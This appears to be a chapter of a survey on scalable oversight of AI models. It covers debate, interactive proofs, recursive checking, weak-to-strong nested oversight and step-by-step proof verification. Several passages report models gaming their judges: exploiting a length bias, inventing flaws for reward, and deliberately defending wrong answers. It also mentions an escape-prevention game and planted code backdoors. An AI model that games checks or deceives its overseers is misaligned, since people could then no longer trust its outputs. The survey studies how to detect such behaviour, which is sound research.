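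In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) used three different judges and required all of them to approve a proof. Their system worked on an open problem about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Twelve proof attempts reached the judges, and none passed. In ten of the twelve votes, however, the Claude judge returned an error or an unreadable response, which the system recorded as a rejection. Even a correct proof would have failed those votes, and nothing alerted the operators to the problem.

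In three of the votes, the Gemini judge approved a proof that the GPT judge rejected. It called one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only judge, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. Most of the twelve attempts came from a Gemini prover, so the judge may have been too lenient toward its own model's work. No expert has ruled on the three disputed proofs, so it isn't certain that GPT was right to reject them, but the disagreement did show that they needed checking.

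Objections could also cause trouble after the votes. The system stored useful results in a shared library, and 24 of its 93 new entries came from the judges' criticisms of rejected proofs. One entry stated that a calculation gives 4/9, "not 5/8". This made sense as a correction to a particular proof, but a prover who found it in the library could mistake it for an established fact about the problem. About 12% of the library's answers to provers cited at least one such entry. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this misled the provers.

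### What the successes had in common

Challengers helped most when they could recognise errors that the judge would have missed, and when the judge verified their objections instead of simply accepting them. A capable challenger isn't enough by itself. DeepMind's challenger could learn which solutions were wrong, but without a word limit it won by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts. Even a capable judge has nothing to check if the challenger overlooks the flaw.

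The challenger's independence from the prover mattered in the research proofs. A fresh copy of the same model undid the leniency that had built up over several rounds, but it did not correct a misreading of the question, which probably takes a different model or a person. The rules also have to give an honest prover a fair chance, by limiting the challenger or letting the prover reply. When a judge fails to answer, the rules have to count that as a failure, not as a verdict.

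Elasky and colleagues suggest testing two of these conditions before relying on a challenger: whether it classifies answers more accurately than the judge, and whether the judge checks the challenger's claims. An operator can run both tests on mathematics problems with known answers. For medical reports, the operator would first need reports with known flaws, including flaws that someone tried hard to hide. None of these experiments used a prover trained to hide one false step among a thousand true ones, so they don't show how often a challenger would find such a step.

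## Can one model be questioned without an opponent?

Debate works only if the challenger can find the flaw and chooses to report it. In the experiments, some challengers bluffed, and a challenger running on the same model as the prover misread the question in the same ways. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore ask whether a judge could question the prover directly, without a second model.

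### Catching a liar with random numbers

In an *interactive proof*, a judge with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover. The judge chooses the questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. An honest prover can always answer, but a lying one has to make every answer fit a false claim, and a random question will probably expose an inconsistency.

Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of true and false, although it is true for only three. The judge writes true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces "x or y" with the expression

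$$g(x,y) = x + y - xy,$$

which equals 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The number of true combinations is now the sum of $g$ over all four. The judge asks the prover to add up the two values of $y$ and leave $x$ open. The correct answer is

$$s(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 1,$$

and $s(0) + s(1) = 3$. The liar needs a total of 4, so it might send $2x + 1$ instead.

The judge then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 57, and substitutes it for $x$. The arithmetic wraps around at 101, as a clock's does at 12, so the liar's formula gives 115, which becomes 14. The judge calculates that $g(57,0) + g(57,1) = 58$, not 14, and rejects the claim. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the liar can escape detection for at most one of the 101 numbers.

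A judge can check four combinations directly, but a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ of them. With this method, the judge replaces one variable per round with a random number and evaluates the formula only once, at the end. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that a more elaborate version works for every problem in PSPACE. The theorem is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for the problems that an interactive proof can settle. A judge can therefore settle the same problems with one untrusted prover as with two perfect debaters.

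### Why the method fails for human judgement

The judge caught the liar by setting $x$ to 57, which is neither true nor false but still gives an algebraic expression a value. A person's judgement can't be evaluated this way. A doctor can say whether one group of patients is similar enough to another, but can't answer a version of the question in which "yes" is replaced by 57.

A proof method is *relativising* if it still works when the computation can query any oracle, such as a doctor. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, but the corresponding theorem about debate does, because the debaters never have to turn the problem into algebra and the judge only asks the oracle an ordinary question at the end. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

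That is a sensible rule of thumb when people judge the answer, but it is too strict when a program can check it. It may also be stricter than necessary, since a method that relativises has to work even if the oracle's answers are random, while real doctors' answers follow patterns that a method might exploit.

A succinct argument is a short proof that a judge can check with much less work than the original computation. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no such method can cover every computation that consults a random oracle, even if the judge may question the prover and the prover has limited computing power. They note that researchers have built succinct arguments for some other kinds of oracle, so the result depends on the oracle having no structure to exploit.

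Chen and colleagues explain the intuition with a program that asks an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A prover who changes a single answer reverses the result. Because the answers are random, the other 999 reveal nothing about the false one, so a judge must check nearly every answer to be confident of finding it.

In doubly-efficient debate, an opponent who knows all 1,000 answers identifies the false one, so the judge needs to ask the oracle only once.

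### Spot checks for robust conclusions

A single prover can still be enough if changing a few answers doesn't change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues call a computation $\varepsilon$-*robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. (If a wrong answer leads to different follow-up questions, those don't count as further errors.)

Their simplest protocol for this case uses cryptography:

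1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree, as provers on rollups do.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the committed answers lead to the claimed conclusion. This is possible because the answers are now ordinary data, so this part of the computation no longer consults the oracle.
3. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, asks the oracle those questions and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the list.

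If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are false, the conclusion is correct anyway. If more are false, the chance that every check misses them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

For $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the judge asks 40 questions, whether the list has 1,000 entries or a million. With 90 questions, the chance of missing the lie falls below 1%.

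Chen and colleagues also give versions that remain sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, and another for oracles with algebraic structure. The permitted error is $2^{-\sigma}$, and $d$ is the number of levels of follow-up questions.

| Setting | Questions the judge puts to the oracle | Sound against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Proportional to $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | Any prover |
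| Robust, with follow-up questions | Roughly proportional to $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | Any prover |
| Robust, using cryptography | $2/\varepsilon$ | Provers with realistic computing power |
| Algebraic oracle, using cryptography | 1 | Provers with realistic computing power |

The single question in the last row works like the choice of 57. The prover commits to one curve through all the questions and another through all the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at a random point. The conclusion doesn't have to be robust, but the oracle has to answer at points that don't correspond to any real question. A doctor can't do this, but a database can if someone has encoded it as a polynomial (a formula built from sums and products).

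### How many real conclusions are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption. They argue that because people make mistakes, a conclusion that depends on every human answer being right isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which real tasks are robust, and haven't tested the protocols.

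Repeating each question and taking the majority answer protects against scattered mistakes, but it helps less against a liar, who can put all the false answers in one place. In a report with 1,000 necessary steps, one false answer overturns the conclusion, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1/1,000 and the formula calls for more than 2,000 checks. If three people answer each question, a liar can overturn the conclusion by changing only two of the 3,000 answers, both about the same step, and the formula then calls for more than 3,000 checks.

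Independent lines of evidence are more useful because the conclusion can still hold if several are lost. But a narrow majority, such as 50 papers out of 99, is as fragile here as it was under fractional block sensitivity, the measure used for debate.

The protocol also assumes that an honest prover knows how the oracle would answer every question. A model would have to predict the doctors' answers. If it gets 2% of them wrong, it passes all 40 checks only about 45% of the time, even though a conclusion with $\varepsilon$ = 5% would tolerate those errors. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches and ask more questions to compensate.

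Finally, the judge needs an exact description of the procedure the prover should follow, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Some systematic reviews come close to having such a description, but most expert reasoning doesn't. According to Chen and colleagues, tasks that nobody knows how to specify are an open problem.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues treat human answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who questions a model and may misread its replies. The claim must be either true or false, and the person must be able to test it in small pieces.

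Their rule for deciding when to stop uses a running score, which starts at 1. Each check has a known limit $q$ on the chance that a false claim passes it when the person makes no mistake. If the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least $c$, the limit becomes

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Each pass multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. The person rejects the claim after any failure, or if time runs out before the score reaches $1/\delta$.

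Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time. Its score then doubles or drops to zero with equal probability, so on average it doesn't rise. A score that starts at 1, can't be negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The rule therefore works for $\delta$ = 5%, no matter how the model adapts its answers.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for each kind of error. If an honest model answers adequately with probability at least $a$ each time, and $K$ passes are enough to reach the threshold, then

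$$\Pr[\text{accept a false claim}] \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\text{accept a true claim}] \ge (ac)^K.$$

More checks make it harder for a false claim to go undetected, but they also give an honest model more chances to answer badly and the person questioning it more chances to make mistakes.

Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule that has to meet 20 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and it violates one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random misses the violation 95% of the time. If the organiser puts each requirement back in the pool after checking it, the chance of missing the violation $n$ times in a row is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% after 59 checks.

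The table shows how the organiser's own mistakes change the result, assuming that the model always answers adequately:

| Chance that the organiser does a check correctly | Checks needed for $\delta$ = 5% | Minimum chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

The last column gives guarantees for the worst case, in which every slip makes a good schedule fail. In practice some slips would be harmless.

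Random checking is a poor choice here because the organiser could check all 20 requirements once. An organiser who is 99% reliable would then accept a good schedule at least 82% of the time and a schedule with a violation at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work only if each has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues' own example has 100 requirements and time for 20 checks. Their rule needs 332 passes if the organiser is 90% reliable. If the organiser picks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on the conversation, the rule needs 1,663, because the model may have steered the follow-up questions away from the problem.

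Zhang and colleagues' more favourable example is the multiplication of two 20 × 20 tables of numbers. The judge multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. They allow at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. Five checks meet both limits, but with four the judge would accept wrong products too often, and with six the judge would reject right ones too often. A single check that repeats the entire multiplication misses the 5% limit, even with the same calculating tool, because they assume that the judge has more to read and remember and is therefore more likely to make a mistake. All the reliability figures in this example are assumptions, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

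Measuring $c$ would be difficult because it has to hold for every answer a model might give. A dishonest model could give accurate answers in a form that is hard to read. An average from a study with cooperative models wouldn't rule this out.

### One model questioning another

The same three researchers also had models do the questioning. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes *Prover-Verifier Deliberation*, in which one model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the judge, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. Unlike a debater, the judge doesn't defend a rival answer and gets no reward for winning. An answer counts as reliable if the judge accepts it and the prover never changed it.

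Sedoc and colleagues used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

| Test | Prover | Judge | Answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
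| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On the science questions, the judges from the Claude and GPT families distinguished good answers from bad ones well, but the Gemini judge rejected many correct answers. On the harder test, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than the rest, although this reversal could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate.

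They say that such a collapse is a warning not to trust the method. But users wouldn't see it, because calculating the last two columns requires the right answers. Users would first have to test the judge on similar questions with known answers.

The results also vary more than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Sedoc and colleagues report that Haiku accepted 77% of the answers on GPQA Diamond, and 84.2% of those were right. A much simpler method did about as well. When they asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only the answers on which all eight attempts agreed, 91.5% were right, covering 72% of the questions. Questioning took about three model calls per question instead of eight, and it caught different mistakes. Haiku rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet had given all eight times. On the 54% of questions where both methods accepted the answer, accuracy was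 96.3%.

A separate judge seems to matter, because when one model both answered and judged in a single response, it always accepted its own answer unless its instructions required at least one challenge.

All of these provers were trying to be right. Zhang and colleagues added a test in which Sonnet knew the correct answer to each GPQA question but was instructed to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could be due to chance. In the ordinary runs, Haiku had accepted 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes. Those may have been harder to catch because they occurred on hard questions, while the deliberate mistakes included easy questions. The test also covered only two ways of deceiving the judge, so these rates don't provide the limit on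 false passes that Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Sedoc and colleagues used existing models without training them further. In a *prover-verifier game*, developers train a prover to convince a weaker model, which learns to check the prover's answers. Zhang and colleagues review this work. Anil and colleagues (2022) and Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) studied when such training leads to a valid proof system. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that it made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. That is useful for a reader of the medical report, but it guarantees no limit on how often a false report would pass.

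*Self-proving models*, by Amit and colleagues, come with a stronger guarantee. The developers write the checking program by hand and train a model to satisfy it. For example, a model could claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42. The program confirms that 6 divides both numbers and asks for a way to write 6 as a combination of them. The model replies

$$6 = 3 \times 30 - 2 \times 42.$$

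Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The program rejects false claims no matter who makes them, but the model's success at proving true ones is an average over many questions, so the model may give a right answer that it can't prove. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach covers only computations for which an interactive proof already exists. Nobody has written such a program for deciding whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare.

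## Can a large check be built from small ones?

No program can decide whether two groups of patients are similar enough to compare, but a person can split the question into smaller ones, such as whether the groups had the same average age. AI models could answer those, or split them again. If people can trust every small answer, they may be able to trust a conclusion that nobody could check directly. *Recursive checking* relies on this idea. It can mean combining the small answers, or having one checker examine another checker's verdict.

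### Splitting the question

In *iterated amplification*, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answers on its own. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person asks one copy which design costs less, another which is more useful and a third what could go wrong, and then weighs the answers. Each question can be split further, for example by asking about construction and maintenance costs separately.

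Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. A person splits questions, gives the parts to copies of the model and combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits and combines.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the copies' help.
4. The main model learns to produce those answers directly.

At first the main model answers at random, and the person can handle only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would have concluded.

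Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions well.

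The finished model also answers directly, possibly by a different method from the one the person used. Someone who receives a medical report from it has no tree of small answers to inspect and has to trust the training.

### Helping people evaluate

*Recursive reward modelling* splits up the evaluation of a model's work. In basic reward modelling, a user gives feedback on the work, a *reward model* learns from that feedback to score it, and the main model trains to earn high scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training one model this way on simple tasks, then using it to help the user evaluate a more capable model, which in turn helps evaluate the next.

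In their example, the user wants to train a model to write fantasy novels but can't read every draft. Earlier models summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user relies on this help to judge the novel. For the medical report, similar models could redo the arithmetic and compare each statement about a trial with the published results.

The helpers have to cover everything that matters. If none of them looks for missing trials, the next model could learn to leave out inconvenient ones. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in training models that delegate work. A reward for solving subtasks doesn't measure whether they were the right subtasks. If the same model writes the marking criteria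 and does the work, rewarding it in both roles for success at the task can raise its marks without improving the work.

### One path or the whole tree

Debate also splits a claim into parts, but it follows only one path through them. Suppose the report's conclusion depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and each of those on another ten. In a debate, a person judges only one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom. Recursive checking uses judgments on all 1,000, so it doesn't need a challenger who can find the flaw, but a mistake in any judgment can spread up to the conclusion.

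If each of the 1,000 answers has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If the conclusion needs every claim to hold, a single wrong answer makes the system reject a true report. Combining the answers takes another 111 steps, and if these have the same error rate, the chance of an error somewhere rises to 67%. Keeping the chance of an error among the 1,000 answers below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per answer. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each level because every answer depended on several from the level below.

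Debate avoids the problem only if the challenger can't predict the judge's mistakes. A judge with the same error rate would misjudge a randomly chosen claim one time in a thousand. But a dishonest challenger who knows which claims the judge will get wrong can steer the debate to one of them, and there is again a 63% chance that at least one such claim exists.

### When repetition repairs errors

One remedy is to put each question to three checkers and take the majority answer. If the checkers make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, and the chance of at least one error among the 1,000 answers falls from 63% to 0.3%.

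*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system took repeated votes on each move, and most moves needed only a few. Every move in this puzzle has one right answer, and the wrong votes were apparently occasional slips that a few more votes could correct.

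Voting can't correct a mistake that all the checkers make. The table shows the chance of at least one error among the 1,000 answers when some of each checker's mistakes come from a blind spot that all of them share:

| Share of mistakes that all checkers make | One checker | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| A tenth | 63% | 10% | 10% |
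| Half | 63% | 39% | 39% |
| All | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Language models share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in all, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains why adding judges helps so little. If the average correlation between two judges is $r$, then $N$ judges are worth

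$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

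A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the gap between the vote and this figure suggests an advantage of optimistic verification. One dissenter can challenge a wrong answer that a vote would have confirmed, provided the judge can recognise that the dissenter is right.

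*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows in theory that requiring every checker to approve runs into the same limit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 false proofs have a flaw that no checker of a certain kind can detect, and that each such checker catches 90% of the other false proofs that reach it. The first checker leaves 190 false proofs, the second 109 and the third 101. Each further approval adds less evidence that a proof is right, because the false proofs that remain are mostly those that every checker misses.

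### What a small question leaves out

A question can also be hard to answer because its context is missing. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the claim. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

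The system accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so 69% of its 49 verdicts were right. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But the researchers chose the passing mark and the method for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. With two other settings, only 59% and 55% of verdicts were right. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, even though each claim had only about four.

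One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through his review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. In one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they did not notice that key evidence was missing.

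A final check of the whole can catch some of these problems. Parts that look right separately may leave a case uncovered, or one part may use another's result where that result's assumptions don't hold. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system for research mathematics that reviews the parts of a proof separately and then the complete proof. The system rejects a proof if any reviewer finds a concrete fatal flaw, however many others approve. But checking the complete proof brings back the original difficulty, because a reviewer has to read and understand the whole argument.

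Even correct parts can add up to a false conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that study whether the next model is safe to use. Suppose ten papers all suggest that it is. If each has an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on one theory about how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%.

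Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate and recursive reward modelling, can't properly combine answers whose errors are related in this way. They also expect some of the smaller questions to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this holds is unknown. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also leaves open which tasks can be usefully split.

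### Checking the checker

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check written proofs. The checker lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. During training, its reward depended on how close this score came to an expert's. The checker could therefore earn full reward for correctly giving a bad proof a low score, even if it had invented the flaws it listed.

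They closed the loophole with a second-level checker, trained on experts' ratings of the first checker's reports, which judged whether the reported flaws existed and whether they justified the score. They then multiplied the first checker's reward by this rating, so inventing flaws lowered the reward. The average rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so its objections apparently became more truthful. Its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

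The second-level checker produced those ratings, so part of the rise may only show that the first checker had learned what the second one rewards. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a firmer standard, comparing the errors a checker reports with those that experts marked in the same proof.

Shao and colleagues also used the two levels to label new training proofs. The first checker examined each proof many times. If enough of its reports gave the same low score and a majority of second-level checks confirmed the flaws they described, the proof received that score. If no check found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every check misses a flaw, the flawed proof counts as correct, and the next checker learns to accept it.

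On competition problems, the finished system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it had used up its 16 rounds. Experts gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether further levels of checking help. Like debate, their method examines one line of criticism in depth instead of covering every part of a task. Some of their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions, others assessed pairs of answers, and others assessed pairs of assessments. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels of checking. The last gain was two questions out of 64. Part of the overall gain comes from extra work, since a vote among seven first answers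 took about as much effort as the third level and reached 86%.

When people checked the work of AI models, the third level did worse than the second in three of four tests. Models gained little from checking each other. A Qwen model found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level when both of the answers or assessments it received were wrong. A Gemma model's rate fell from 14% at the first level to 3% at the third. A higher level can help choose between two assessments, but it rarely finds an error that both have missed.

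### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They used Elo ratings, the system that rates chess players, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of games. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities:

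$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

Here $G_j$ is the overseer's rating at step $j$, and $H_j$ is the rating of the model it oversees.

Each step is easier when it is shorter, but more steps are needed and all of them must succeed. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer. In a game that favours neither side, one large step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the chance that every step succeeds is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three.

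Engels and colleagues measured how models performed in four games and calculated the best result for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

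The figure for debate is barely better than a coin toss, and the estimates fall as the gap grows. These estimates come from curves fitted to single-step games, and the researchers never ran a complete chain. They warn that errors at different steps may affect each other. The models they tested are also now old.

In three of the games, greater general ability helped overseers more than their opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponents more, mainly because more of the stronger models' backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker ones, so the result gives little reason to expect stronger models to be better at hiding a false step in a medical report.

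## What does checking every step achieve?

Recursive checking creates smaller questions for models or people to answer, while *process verification* checks each step the prover has already written, as well as the final answer. Wrong steps can still lead to a right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes correctly gets 1/4, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16.

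Nobody has an answer key for the medical report. Short of running a new trial, a reader has only its steps to go on.

### Training a model to score steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early study, compared grading final answers with grading reasoning steps in school mathematics. It concluded that feedback on final answers is enough to train a model that rarely gets the answer wrong, but that making reasoning errors rare as well requires feedback on the steps, or something that approximates it.

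For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked about 800,000 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and a *process reward model* was trained to predict their marks. Such a model can pick, from many solutions to one problem, the one whose steps look soundest. At every amount of training data, it did better than models trained on outcomes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8% and notes that the labels took a lot of paid work.

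*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human markers with a calculation. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this kind of labelling, a model continues the solution $N$ times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer $v^*$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_j = v^*]$$

If six of eight continuations from step 4 end in the right answer, step 4 scores 0.75. Training on such scores raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. When the scores were also used to choose among several answers, accuracy rose to 89.1%.

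*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores show whether a step *could* lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. A false step can score well if the continuations usually correct it. The method also needs a known answer, so it can't label the steps of the medical report. And a model trained against the scores can learn to exploit their flaws, according to *VeriGate* (2026), much as DeepMind's prover learned to exploit its judge.

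### Finding the first wrong step

A challenger needs to know where the error is. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find it by giving the model a worked solution and asking for the earliest wrong step, or for confirmation that there is none. It asks for the earliest because a later step may follow correctly from a false one, and it is then unclear whether to call the later step wrong.

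The usual score is the harmonic mean of how often the model identifies the faulty step in flawed solutions and how often it accepts correct ones. A model that approves everything therefore scores zero. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), process reward models did poorly on the harder problems from the start, often worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step.

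Pandit and colleagues made a harder test from 200 solutions that leading models wrote for olympiad-level problems, most of which required a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. The best process reward model scored 37.3 on this test, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 because it approved almost everything. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked for the first error and 75.7 when it had to judge every step.

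Newer models do well on the easier problems. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench solutions. The model identified the exact step with the error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. But it also had the reference solution, which a challenger normally lacks.

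Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how much being given the correct answer helps models find errors in reasoning. They collected 237 solutions by three leading models to hard physics questions and had eight other models check them. On average, the checkers identified the first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions without the correct answer and 38% with it. Having the answer made them much better at detecting that a solution was flawed when its final answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step.

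Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers a false "correct answer" that matched the solution's mistake. In 98 of the 177 cases where a checker had earlier found the exact error without seeing any answer, it now approved the solution. A judge who believes a treatment works may overlook errors in the same way, so it seems wise to hide the conclusion from whoever checks the steps.

Part of the low score comes from the task itself. In a pilot, pairs of physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that the first step a checker rejects may be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. This needn't matter much for a challenge, because a challenger who shows that step 412 is false has defeated the argument even if the first mistake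 was at step 405.

Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted one illogical step in each of 450 sound solutions. Three models from 2025 reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions and located it exactly in 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. When Mittal and Arike instead deleted 70% of the middle steps, the models still rated the reasoning about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

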